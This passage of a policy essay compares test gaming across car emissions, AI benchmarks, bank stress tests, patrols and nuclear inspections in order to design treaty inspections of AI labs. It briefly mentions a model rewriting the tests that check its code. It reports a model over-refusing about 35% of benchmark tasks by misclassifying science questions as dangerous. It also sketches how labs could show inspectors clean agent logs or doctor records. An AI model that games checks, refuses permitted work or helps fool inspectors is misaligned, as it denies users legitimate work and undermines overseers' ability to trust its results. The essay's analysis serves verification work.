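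Public ranges still let a maker know which conditions will not be tested. If the rules exclude very cold days, for example, a maker can weaken the emission controls on those days without any risk from the official test. Independent testers can look for weakened controls in these gaps, as ICCT (2019) did with Mercedes diesels by changing the test conditions step by step. Its engineers drove the old European laboratory cycle on a track instead of on rollers, repeated one road trip four times, and drove the same urban lap 14 times in a row. They concluded that two models, the C180 and C200, probably used several defeat devices that favoured the conditions of the official laboratory test.

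Varying the route also fails to expose a cheat that doesn't depend on the route. Contag and colleagues found that the Fiat 500X, a diesel car sold in Europe, used a simple timer. After 26 minutes and 40 seconds, longer than the European laboratory cycle then in force, the car cleaned its nitrogen oxide trap less often. A secret 20-minute laboratory cycle would have missed this whatever speeds it used, but a long drive on an ordinary road could catch it. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a test, and had not acknowledged a defeat device when Contag and colleagues published their analysis.

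The Passat software of December 2014 had profiles wide enough to fit the WLTP, the laboratory cycle that Europe adopted in 2017. This suggests that some makers prepared for tests that did not apply yet, but Contag and colleagues call their list of matching cycles an upper bound, so the fit may be a side effect of the wide profiles.

The WLTP also gave carmakers a reason to record high emissions. The EU planned to set future carbon dioxide targets as percentage cuts from the levels recorded under the new cycle, so a higher starting figure would make the later targets easier to meet. In 2018 the European Commission reported signs that makers were declaring higher values than their cars produced. It also cited cars that had started the test with a flat battery or with the stop-start system switched off, both of which raise fuel use. The EU responded by basing the targets on measured values instead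 of declared ones. If a treaty capped automated research at a share of each lab's current level, labs would have the same incentive to pad their logs before the baseline year.

Grundler thought the European reforms were far from enough. He told the European Parliament in 2016 that regulators must also test cars already in use and have the authority to act on what they find, according to Fortune (2016).

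### Whether an undisclosed test is fair

An honest maker has grounds to object to a secret test. It can't practice the test beforehand or repeat it to check the regulator's result. A regulator could give one company a harder route than another, and nobody outside would know. Emissions also vary with conditions, even in cars that aren't built to cheat. When Car C in the West Virginia study climbed the mountain road, it weighed 2,903 kg with its instruments and two people aboard, about 400 kg more than in its certification test. An agency that had treated the result as proof of a violation might have punished the maker for emissions caused by the extra weight and the climb.

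The usual reply is that the standard stays public and only the test conditions vary. Every maker knows that the law bans defeat devices and knows the exceptions, such as settings needed to start the engine or prevent an accident. A maker whose emissions controls work the same way on every normal trip doesn't need to prepare for a particular test. This reply is convincing for the ban but weaker for the numerical limit, because American law required cars to meet that limit over the published test cycles and, at the time of the study, had no on-road requirement for cars.

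The EPA can avoid most of the unfairness by using a secret test to open an investigation, the purpose stated in its letter, rather than to decide one. The maker then gets a chance to explain. ICCT (2016) notes that American rules require makers to declare every auxiliary device that alters the emissions controls, justify it, and list the conditions it senses. The EPA can therefore compare an odd result on the road with the declaration, and an undeclared device is an offence in itself. Inspectors of AI labs could work the same way, using a secret query to raise a suspicion and disclosed ones to settle it.

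But they would find the secret query much harder to obtain. Anyone can rent a car and measure its exhaust, which reveals the levels of a few gases but nothing about how the engine works, whereas an AI lab's logs belong to the lab and describe its methods. A closer equivalent in the car industry is reading the engine's software, which Contag and colleagues found to be at least a hundred times faster than a test on rollers. They relied partly on confidential Bosch documents, leaked to car enthusiasts, that described the engine's control functions in detail. Even then, their program could detect only cheats that used distance curves, so it could not have caught Fiat's timer.

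## AI developers and known tests: leaderboards, leaked questions and private test sets

AI labs have years of experience with tests whose form they know in advance. These tests, called benchmarks, measure a model's abilities, so a lab that fails one breaks no rule. But a high score attracts customers and investors, so labs have a motive much like Volkswagen's to prepare for the test instead of improving the product.

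People often confuse three causes of an undeserved score. A developer may deliberately tune a model to a test, or enter a special version of it. It may accidentally train the model on the test's questions because they were in the web pages it collected. Or the model itself may cheat, for example by rewriting the tests meant to check its code, which its developer never wanted. Only the first is gaming by the host. The other two can also make a result worthless, but they don't prove that the lab acted in bad faith.

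### Choosing the best of many private entries

Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads two anonymous answers and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also common in sports rankings. If models i and j have scores s_i and s_j, then

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_j − s_i)/400))

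A model with a lead of 100 points should therefore win about 64% of the time.

Developers can game the Arena even though they don't know what the next visitor will ask. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers were entering many versions of a model under private names and publishing only the best. They combined records of 2 million votes with data on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google in the first three months of 2025. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that read images. According to the paper's conference abstract, Meta released one model after testing the 27, and it entered the leaderboard in second place.

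Part of the advantage is luck. Each measured score ŝ is a version's true quality plus some error, because the site collects a limited number of votes. If a developer enters N versions of similar quality, the best score will on average be higher than a typical one:

E[max(ŝ_1, …, ŝ_N)] > E[ŝ_k]

This holds whenever N is at least 2 and the scores vary at all. It is the innocent-looking side of Goodhart's law.

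The size of the advantage is in dispute. In one place, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions; in another, they report about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena, which runs the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends on a spread the researchers picked arbitrarily. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

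The two sides' figures imply very different spreads of scores. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of 10 is on average 1.54σ above the mean, the best of 20 is 1.87σ above, and the best of 50 is 2.25σ above. The researchers' figures then imply a σ of about 65 or 27 points, and LMArena's implies about 5. With 3,000 votes, chance alone would spread the scores of identical models by about 6 points, so LMArena's estimate seems to reflect only chance and leave out real differences between versions.

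Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the live site. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the error margins of the identical copies overlap, but a developer allowed to publish only the higher score still benefits from chance.

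LMArena's stronger argument is that votes cast after a model's release gradually correct a lucky score. But those votes don't correct for a version that suits Arena voters better than it suits other users. LMArena doesn't see this as a problem, because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Whether this counts as gaming depends on whether leaderboard readers want to know what Arena voters like or how good the model is in general.

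Developers also collect the visitors' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. In a training experiment, they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that the model would gain as much on the Arena itself. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

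These developers gained an advantage without knowing any questions in advance. They needed only repeated attempts, a score after each one and the right to hide the failures. A lab with the same rights in an inspection could adjust its records until an inspector's secret query found no problems, without reading the query. Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish every score and cap the number of versions a developer can test at once, perhaps at three. The site's rules of April 2026, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allow several private versions and still let a developer withdraw one, but they mark a score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the release. An inspector would need the stricter rule, under which every run counts.

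### The Llama 4 model that the public did not get

In April 2025, Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a high Arena score that a different version had earned. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Meta's fine print described the Arena entry as an "experimental chat version" that it had optimised for conversation. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the votes and added the downloadable model to the site (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The downloadable model did much worse, and Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user who found it in 32nd place.

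LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Meta replied that it experiments with all types of custom variants. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in the company's favour that the rules did not forbid customised versions and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". It also reports that Meta denied training on test sets. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun later told the Financial Times, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was about to start his own company, but his account agrees with what Meta had already conceded in its fine print about the Arena.

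This was deliberate tuning, whether or not it broke a rule. An AI lab could similarly show inspectors the logs of a well-behaved AI agent while another agent does the forbidden work. The Arena now requires written confirmation that a model tested just before release is identical to the public version, and it removes the entry if the two differ. A sealed machine could provide stronger evidence by comparing the hashes of the tested model and the model in daily use, if the inspector can measure both.

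A mismatch can also arise without any attempt to game the test. When evaluators ran Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, on a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, it refused about 35% of the tasks because its safeguards misclassified science questions as dangerous. The system then switched to an older model partway through and recorded the change in a separate log, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. An evaluator who missed that log would have credited Fable 5 with the older model's work.

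### Accidental training on SWE-bench

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. Each problem comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the bug report and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check its solution. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

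A model taking SWE-bench Verified has no access to the tests, but the projects are public and many AI developers train on them, so the repair and the discussion around it may already be in the training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an automated search for such exposure. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the problem, the tests and the original human repair. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to get another model to reproduce those details, while other models judged how much it reproduced and whether GPT-5 had revealed the answer.

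OpenAI's search covered GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, from three different companies. For some problems, each model reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem. Gemini did so from little more than a problem's ID. This is good evidence that all three had trained on some of the material, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points this training added to their scores, and it offered no evidence that any company had done this on purpose.

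In a separate check, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In one case, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but the bug report didn't mention that name. A model could supply the name if it had seen the original repair, but an equally good repair written from scratch would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning drew on release notes that described the later change.

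The best scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, when OpenAI concluded that further gains increasingly reflected models' exposure to the test. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now carries the label "Flawed".

Publication let the answers leak into training data, but it also allowed OpenAI to find the broken tests. OpenAI recommended the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then estimated in *Separating signal from noise* that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. Experienced engineers had written or reviewed these tests, so an inspector's secret queries would probably contain errors as well. The lab could not see the queries in advance to point out the errors, so someone both sides trust would have to check them first, perhaps the kind of accrediting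 body that Bucknall and colleagues suggest.

### Why a private test set leaks

The obvious remedy is to keep the questions private. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI on the principle, stated in its *ARC Prize Verified*, that "the test taker must not know what the test will be". It publishes some puzzles for practice and divides the rest into a semi-private set and a fully private set. In the second version of the test, each of these two sets has 120 puzzles, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

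The semi-private set exists because developers keep their best models on their own servers, so the foundation has to send its puzzles there to test them. Encryption protects a puzzle in transit, but the server must decrypt it before the model can work on it. The developer can then copy it, and ordinary logging may do so automatically. The foundation keeps the solutions, but people can solve these puzzles, so a developer's staff could work out the answers from a copy.

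For the fully private set, the ARC Prize Foundation runs the contestant's program on a machine without internet access, so the questions can't leak. The foundation's *ARC Prize 2025* notes that this rules out any model that runs on its developer's servers, including GPT and Claude. The foundation therefore can't use its best-protected questions to test the models most people want to know about.

The foundation protects the semi-private set mainly through contracts in which developers promise to keep no data. It also releases a new version of the test about once a year, so old leaks stop being useful, and compares scores on the public and semi-private puzzles. Developers can practise on the public puzzles, so a narrowing gap between the two scores may mean that the semi-private ones have leaked. The gap would also narrow if a model became good enough to solve nearly all the puzzles.

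In June 2026, the contracts failed to cover one important model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released it under terms that kept every prompt and answer for at least 30 days, according to a page on the company's support site. Anthropic kept the data to watch for misuse, a reasonable aim unrelated to benchmarks. It said it would not train new models on the data, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. The ARC Prize Foundation still declined to run its verified tests. Less than three months later, Anthropic dropped the requirement after business customers objected, as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports. A sealed machine like those Google used in its 2026 pilots would avoid the conflict, because the developer never sees the questions.

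OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It can see the problems and solutions, except for a held-out set of 50. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI, because its contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose its involvement. Epoch AI named OpenAI as a partner shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model, but did not say who could see the problems. Many of the contributing mathematicians did not know that an AI company was paying.

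*‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reports that critics protested in January 2025. An Epoch AI reply on the forum page *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* acknowledged OpenAI's access and said that a verbal agreement ruled out training on the problems. It also cited the held-out set as a safeguard, but *bruce's Shortform* relayed a clarification that this set did not exist yet. OpenAI's access does not prove that it misused the problems, but outsiders could not check whether it kept the verbal agreement.

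The five sets differ in what reaches the developer:

| Test set | Questions | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI public | yes | yes |
| ARC-AGI semi-private | yes, under a promise to delete them | no |
| ARC-AGI fully private | no | no |
| FrontierMath, 250 problems | yes | yes |
| FrontierMath, 50 held out | yes | no |

Epoch AI can compare a model's score on the 50 held-out problems with its score on the other 250. A much lower score on the 50 would suggest that the model had trained on the solutions to the rest. But this comparison would miss modest training on the solutions, because chance alone can produce a gap of up to about 15 percentage points for a model that solves about half of the problems, even if both sets are equally hard. OpenAI also receives the 50 questions, so it could in principle hire mathematicians to solve them.

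### What an audit can guarantee against a host that lies

Private questions help only if the model responds to testers as it does to everyone else. Researchers who work on "manipulation-proof" auditing don't assume this. They usually study fairness. For example, an auditor may want to measure the gap between two groups' loan approval rates under a lender's model. The lender could show the auditor a fair model, then switch to an unfair one that makes more money.

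*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) describes a defence that Yan and Zhang proposed in 2022. The auditor records the model's answers and uses what it knows about the type of model to choose its questions. For example, if a lender's model approves everyone above a certain credit score, an auditor can halve the range with each question and locate the cutoff to within about a thousandth of the range in ten questions. If the lender later moves the cutoff by more than that, the model will contradict a recorded answer. The guarantee holds even if the questions are not secret, but only for simple models. Yan and Zhang demonstrated their method only on linear models and two small datasets. A large neural network can fit almost any set of answers, so ten answers reveal little about how it will answer another question.

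*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) studies the worst case for the auditor, in which the platform receives all the questions at once and can recognise every one. A dishonest platform can then manipulate the fairness measure quite easily, and more easily than if the questions arrived one at a time. The proposed defence is for the auditor to predict how an honest model would answer, for instance by training a model on public data, and to suspect manipulation when the platform's answers differ too much from that prediction. The auditor must never accuse an honest platform, which limits how strict the auditor can be.

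*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for an auditor to question a model without the provider learning the questions. The provider doesn't have to change its model or how it runs. It can still lie, but Godinot and colleagues prove that it then needs many more false answers to hide unfairness, which makes the lies easier to detect afterwards.

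Suppose, for example, that the lender approves 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B. If it can tell the groups apart, it can cut the gap from 20 points to 2 by changing 18 of group B's refusals into approvals. If it can't, it has to change refusals in both groups at the same rate. Changing a share f of all refusals leaves a gap of 20 × (1 − f) points, so to reach 2 points the lender must set f = 0.9 and give 90 false answers out of 200. It would then seem to approve 95% of applicants, when in fact it approves half.

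The auditor's predictions also become more useful. If its model wrongly predicts a quarter of an honest lender's answers, the auditor will see about 50 mismatches in 200 answers. The 18 false answers would add only about nine mismatches, which could be chance, but the 90 false answers would add about 45.

To catch the lie, the auditor still needs something to compare the answers with, such as the decisions real applicants received. An inspector of an AI lab would similarly need records that the lab could not change once the questions began.

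## Bank stress tests: when keeping the test secret helps and when it hurts

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs an annual stress test that estimates how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession. For years, the Fed used each bank's balance sheet from 31 December and announced the hypothetical recession by the following 15 February. By the time of the announcement, a bank could no longer improve its result by selling its riskiest loans. The Fed also withheld much of its method for calculating the results. After banks sued over that secrecy, it published the method.

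### What the Fed published and what it withheld

The test began as an emergency measure in 2009, when investors had stopped believing banks' own accounts of their losses. Regulators tested 19 institutions and required ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion. Michael Barr, now a Fed governor, worked at the Treasury at the time and recounts this in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). Congress made the test permanent in 2010.

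The Fed first writes a recession scenario, which sets the path of unemployment, house prices, interest rates and other variables. It then uses 21 models to project each bank's revenue, costs and losses over nine quarters, according to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). The Fed assumes each bank's balance sheet doesn't change during the recession, so a bank can't pass by planning to cut its lending.

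The result affects how much capital, or loss-absorbing money from shareholders, the bank must hold. Regulators measure capital as a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted by risk. Since 2020, each bank has had to hold a buffer above the ordinary minimum:

buffer = (starting ratio − lowest projected ratio) + planned dividends

For example, a bank's capital ratio might start at 12% and fall to 9% at the worst point, and the bank might plan to pay out 0.5% in dividends over a year. Its buffer is then 3.5%, or $35 billion if it has $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets. The buffer cannot fall below 2.5%, but above that floor a bank gains directly from a milder result.

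Until 2019, the Fed gave only a broad description of its models. It then began to publish more detail on their structure and main variables, along with ranges of loss rates for the banks' actual loans and the losses the models predicted on portfolios of hypothetical loans (Federal Reserve, 2019). But it still did not fully reveal the models, as Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) notes. By mid-February, a bank therefore knew the test scenarios but not exactly how the Fed would calculate its results.

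### How banks could use the models

The Fed resisted full disclosure because it feared that banks would tailor their portfolios to the models. Every model overestimates some risks and underestimates others, and a bank that has the equations can look for the underestimates. For example, a bank might move $10 billion from loans that would lose 5% in a recession to loans that would lose 7%. If the Fed's model is right about the old loans but predicts a loss of only 4% on the new ones, the projected loss falls from $500 million to $400 million. The bank can then hold less capital, even though its real loss in a recession would rise to $700 million.

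In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), Barr expects banks to do this and to make temporary changes to look safe on the test date. He also expects them to crowd into the same favoured assets and to copy the Fed's models instead of studying their own risks. One error in a model could then hurt many banks at once.

Banks have already gamed the test without the full models. In the late 2010s, some bought "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test scenario. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. The hedges cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. Barr argues that they offered no credible protection, because renewing them would have become far too expensive once a real downturn began.

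Barr tells this story as a warning against disclosure, but it also shows that keeping the models secret can do little good when banks can predict the scenario. The banks only needed to know that the Fed would test them against a deep recession. Supervisors eventually dealt with the hedges by examining the banks directly rather than hiding more of the test. An AI lab could likewise guess that inspectors will search for unapproved training runs, even if it never sees their script.

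### The lawsuit and the Fed's change of policy

In December 2024, bank trade associations sued the Fed. They argued that a test that sets capital requirements works like a regulation, so the Fed should publish drafts of its models and scenarios for public comment. The Fed announced that month that it would propose to do so. Barr says the Fed was partly anticipating the lawsuit and partly responding to it. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, supported the change and regretted that it had taken a lawsuit, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), whose publisher was one of the plaintiffs. She criticised the old test for its limited transparency, large swings from year to year and lack of a meaningful appeals process.

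In October 2025, the Fed published the equations, variables and coefficients of its models. It also proposed inviting comments each year on the scenarios and on any material change to the models. It expected these changes to help banks plan better, outside experts find mistakes, and investors judge banks more accurately. Governor Stephen Miran argued that the test had not yet faced the scrutiny that disclosure would bring, American Banker reported. OpenAI similarly found many broken problems in a public coding benchmark by examining its tests.

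The proposal kept some protection against gaming. The Fed would publish the draft scenario earlier, in the autumn, to leave time for comments. It therefore proposed to move the balance-sheet date to the earlier date of 30 September, so that banks would still see the scenario only after their books had closed. The Fed also preferred ranges to exact formulas for several scenario variables. For example, the gap between mortgage rates and the yield on ten-year government bonds would rise by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, to at least 3 points. The Fed considered a fixed rise of one point, which would have been easier to predict, but wanted room to respond to new risks.

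Testing a bank on the assets it held on a fixed date works well when the question changes every year but poorly when the model stays the same. A bank that knows the model can hold assets that score well under it all year, with no need to rearrange them. Similarly, a lab that faced the same script every year could write its logs to suit the script from the start, so making it commit to those logs before each inspection would not help.

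Barr was the only governor to vote against the proposal. He warned of a "one-way ratchet", because banks would complain about models that overstated their losses and keep quiet about those that understated them. He calculated that the new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital in the 2024 or 2025 test by about $115 billion. The Fed answered that a new revenue model would largely offset this, but Barr doubted that the offset would last, since that model relies partly on the banking industry's own estimates. The $115 billion excludes any effect of gaming. Barr complained that the Fed had not tried to estimate that effect, although it accepted that gaming would increase.

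Supporters of the change trust examiners to catch what the test misses. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, quotes one supervisor's promise to watch for changes in banks' portfolios and make sure the banks hold enough capital. Such monitoring eventually worked with the macro hedges, but it means a disclosed test still depends on examiners whose questions the banks don't know in advance.

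In February 2026, the Fed left the banks' buffers unchanged until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on the models (Federal Reserve, 2026). *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026) objected that this froze the buffers at outdated levels. If AI labs could comment on every new query, inspectors could wait a year to ask about a training method that the labs had already replaced.

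The Fed voted six to one on 30 September 2026 to adopt the final rules (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026). According to the Brazilian outlet TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste*, the rules largely follow the proposals, and from 2028 the Fed will average each bank's last two results. The Fed expects this and the other changes to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing total requirements. It will also test banks with large trading businesses against two market shocks each year instead of one, and count the larger loss. A bank that hedges against one shock may still fail on the other, so this change makes the test harder to game.

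As Barr points out, the Fed can't make its published models secret again unless it changes them materially. Treaty parties that are unsure how much to disclose therefore have a reason to start with less, since they can publish a query later.

### What secrecy costs an honest bank

Barr and the banks agree that secrecy leads banks to hold extra capital, since a bank that can't predict its test result holds more in case the result is bad. Barr thinks this is good because it makes banks safer, but the banks object that they could lend the money or pay it to shareholders.

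Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, analyse this trade-off in a formal model of a regulator and a bank. The regulator decides how much of its stress-test model to reveal and how hard to make the test, and the bank then decides what to invest in. A bank that knows the stress-test model can game it, but one that doesn't may avoid investments that would benefit society because it fears failing the test. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia published an early version of the paper in 2017, when the Fed was still withholding most of its methods.

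Keeping the test secret can deter useful lending. Suppose a new kind of useful loan is worth 1 to a bank, and failing the stress test would cost it 10. The bank doesn't know the Fed's model but thinks there is a 20% chance that these loans would make it fail. The expected cost is 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is more than the loans are worth, so it doesn't lend. If the Fed published the model, the bank would learn whether it would pass with these loans, and 80% of the time it would go ahead.

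Now suppose the bank is considering a harmful loan that is also worth 1 to it and has an 80% chance of making it fail the test. While the model is secret, the expected cost of 8 deters the bank. Once the model is public, the bank makes the loan in the 20% of cases where the model misses the danger. Disclosure therefore allows both more useful lending and more harmful lending, and the regulator has to decide which effect matters more.

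The regulator may be able to avoid this choice by keeping the model secret but making the test easier. If useful loans had only a 5% chance of failing the test, the expected cost would fall to 0.5 and the bank would lend. Harmful loans might still fail half the time, at an expected cost of 5, enough to deter the bank. Leitner and Williams show that an easier test can solve the underinvestment problem in their model too.

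They also find that some disclosure may be best, for example if banks have a high appetite for risk or if a shortage of capital does little harm. The example suggests why appetite matters. If the harmful loan were worth 9 to the bank, the expected cost of 8 under secrecy would not deter it. If the model were published, the bank would at least avoid the loan in the 80% of cases where the bank knew it would fail and pay 10. Disclosure can also be partial. Under a cutoff rule, for example, the regulator reveals its model on one side of a threshold and keeps it secret on the other.

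Leitner and Williams (2017) add that a regulator who can set the passing standard should not keep the test fully secret if they are uncertain enough about the bank's characteristics. Inspectors visiting an AI lab for the first time would probably be in this position, because they would not know how valuable the lab's permitted projects were or how easily a false alarm would make the lab abandon them.

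### The AI lab that gives up permitted research

A lab that obeys a treaty could behave like the bank that gives up useful loans. For example, a lab might want to study whether AI agents can be trusted to modify training code. The treaty permits this as safety research, but the logs would look much like those of a forbidden project. Suppose the experiment is worth 1 to the lab and has a 20% chance of being flagged, and a flag would mean a loss of 10 from halted work and exposed secrets. The expected loss is 2, so the lab will cancel the experiment. Secret queries would then hold back the research that the treaty was meant to protect, and the most cautious labs would give up the most.

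Inspectors could reduce this drawback by flagging only clear cases, which corresponds to the easier test. They could also publish how their software classifies a set of invented experiments, as the Fed publishes results for invented loans. A lab could then judge, without seeing the query, whether its own experiment was likely to pass. But each example also reveals something about what the query flags, and a dishonest lab with enough examples could work out the query.

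A better remedy is to reduce the harm a false alarm does to an innocent lab. If a flag led only to a confidential review, the lab might lose 3 instead of 10. Its expected loss would fall to 0.6, so it would go ahead, while the penalty for a confirmed violation could stay at 10 or more. This depends on the review being quick and accurate, and on the lab being able to clear itself without handing over its methods.

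Barr recommends something similar for banks. He would set capital buffers by public regulation and use the stress test mainly to inform supervisors, who could order a particular bank to hold more capital in exceptional cases. A bad result would no longer raise a bank's buffer automatically. The EPA already uses its undisclosed emissions tests this way, to open investigations rather than decide them. In Barr's view, the Fed would then have no legal reason to publish its models. Banks would also gain less from gaming them, though their capital requirements would reflect their individual risks less closely. The Bank Policy Institute, one of the plaintiffs, rejected the plan as poor policy and inconsistent with the law, according to Banking Dive.

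### Hidden and announced patrols

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear asks when a test should be predictable. He compares an exam to a police force that can patrol only part of a road network. If the police announce where they are, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else, like students who study only what is on the exam. Drivers have to consider the risk on every road when the police hide.

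Imagine 100 miles of road with patrols on 10 of them. Speeding on any mile is worth 1 to a driver, and a patrol catches everyone who speeds on its mile. The better policy depends on the fine:

| Fine | Hidden patrols | Announced patrols |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Expected fine of 0.5 per mile: drivers speed on all 100 miles | Drivers obey the limit on 10 miles |
| 20 | Expected fine of 2 per mile: drivers obey the limit on all 100 miles | Drivers obey the limit on 10 miles |

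With a fine of 5, hidden patrols are useless because drivers accept a 10% chance of losing 5 for a gain of 1, while announced patrols protect 10 miles. With a fine of 20, hidden patrols protect the whole network, while announced ones still protect only 10 miles.

Let p be the chance that a patrol covers a given mile, F the fine and g the gain from speeding. Hidden patrols deter drivers if

p × F > g

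Announced patrols deter drivers from speeding on the patrolled miles if the fine, F, exceeds the gain from speeding, g. In the example, the police should announce their patrols if the fine is between 1 and 10 and hide them if it is above 10. A fine below 1 deters nobody either way. More patrols have the same effect as a higher fine, so with a fine of 5 the police could deter speeding on the whole network by hiding patrols on more than 20 miles. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear 2004), an earlier version of the paper, also advises secrecy when police are plentiful or the fine is high relative to the gain.

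The police can also disclose part of the plan. With 10 patrols and a fine of 5, they could announce that all the patrols will be on a certain 40-mile stretch but not say which miles. The chance of meeting a patrol there rises to 25%, which raises the expected fine to 1.25. Drivers now obey the limit on 40 miles instead of 10 or none. Inspectors who can impose only a weak penalty could do the same by naming the few computing clusters that matter most and drawing their queries at random within them.

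The analogy overstates the benefit of disclosure in one respect. A driver can avoid a ticket from an announced patrol only by slowing down, so the patrol makes that mile safer. A lab that learns of a query in advance may be able to falsify the log and continue the work the query was meant to detect. Announced checks are therefore most useful where faking compliance is nearly as difficult or expensive as complying, as it might be when inspectors count the chips in a building.

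Real drivers also differ in how much they gain from speeding. With a fine of 5, hidden patrols would still deter anyone who gains less than 0.5. Secret checks may likewise deter some AI labs, especially those that expect to gain little from the forbidden research. But a treaty has to deter the lab or state that expects to gain the most.

### What a treaty can threaten

A state can fine a company that breaks its laws, but no court can reliably collect a fine from a great power. The penalty for violating a treaty therefore depends on who ordered the violation. If a lab cheats without its government's knowledge, the government can fine it, close its clusters or prosecute its managers. If the government ordered the work, it won't punish the lab, so the other parties have to respond with sanctions or export controls, or by resuming their own research.

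The last of these may be the most powerful, because it takes away the benefit that brought the violator into the treaty. Suppose a state values secret research at 10 and would lose 15 if the treaty collapsed. To deter it, inspectors would need a chance of detection above 10/15, or about 67%. In the earlier example with 40 checks, five secret checks would be enough if the host could doctor its records against 30 of the 40, but not if it could doctor them against 35.

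The penalty also shrinks if detection comes late. A state that expected automated research to give it a decisive lead might not care about the treaty's collapse once it had that lead, and the other parties might no longer be able to impose sanctions that hurt. If the loss fell from 15 to 8, no amount of inspection would deter a state that gained 10, because even certain detection would leave it better off. Inspectors would then need to find the violation early enough for others to stop the work, rather than rely on the penalty to deter it.

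The other parties must also be willing to carry out the threat. Ending the treaty would hurt them as well, so they might overlook a small violation, especially if their only evidence came from a secret query whose result the accused state called a mistake. They could agree on smaller penalties in advance, such as extra inspections or a month's shutdown of the cluster involved. A state would be more likely to believe these threats, but the penalties might not outweigh the value of the forbidden research. In that case, Lazear's reasoning supports concentrating the checks on a few important clusters rather than spreading them across everything the lab runs.

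## Iraq, 1980s to 1998: predictable inspections, surprise inspections and spying

Inspectors who concentrate on a few important places leave the host free to work in the others. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, had this problem in Iraq in the 1980s. Its inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad twice a year while Iraq developed a weapons programme elsewhere on the same site. After the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors could go anywhere without notice. They uncovered most of the nuclear programme, but American intelligence used the inspections to listen to Iraqi communications.

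### Four buildings, twice a year

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check its nuclear material. Routine inspections covered only "strategic points" that both sides had agreed on. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) lists those at Tuwaitha as two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together took up little more than a quarter of the site.

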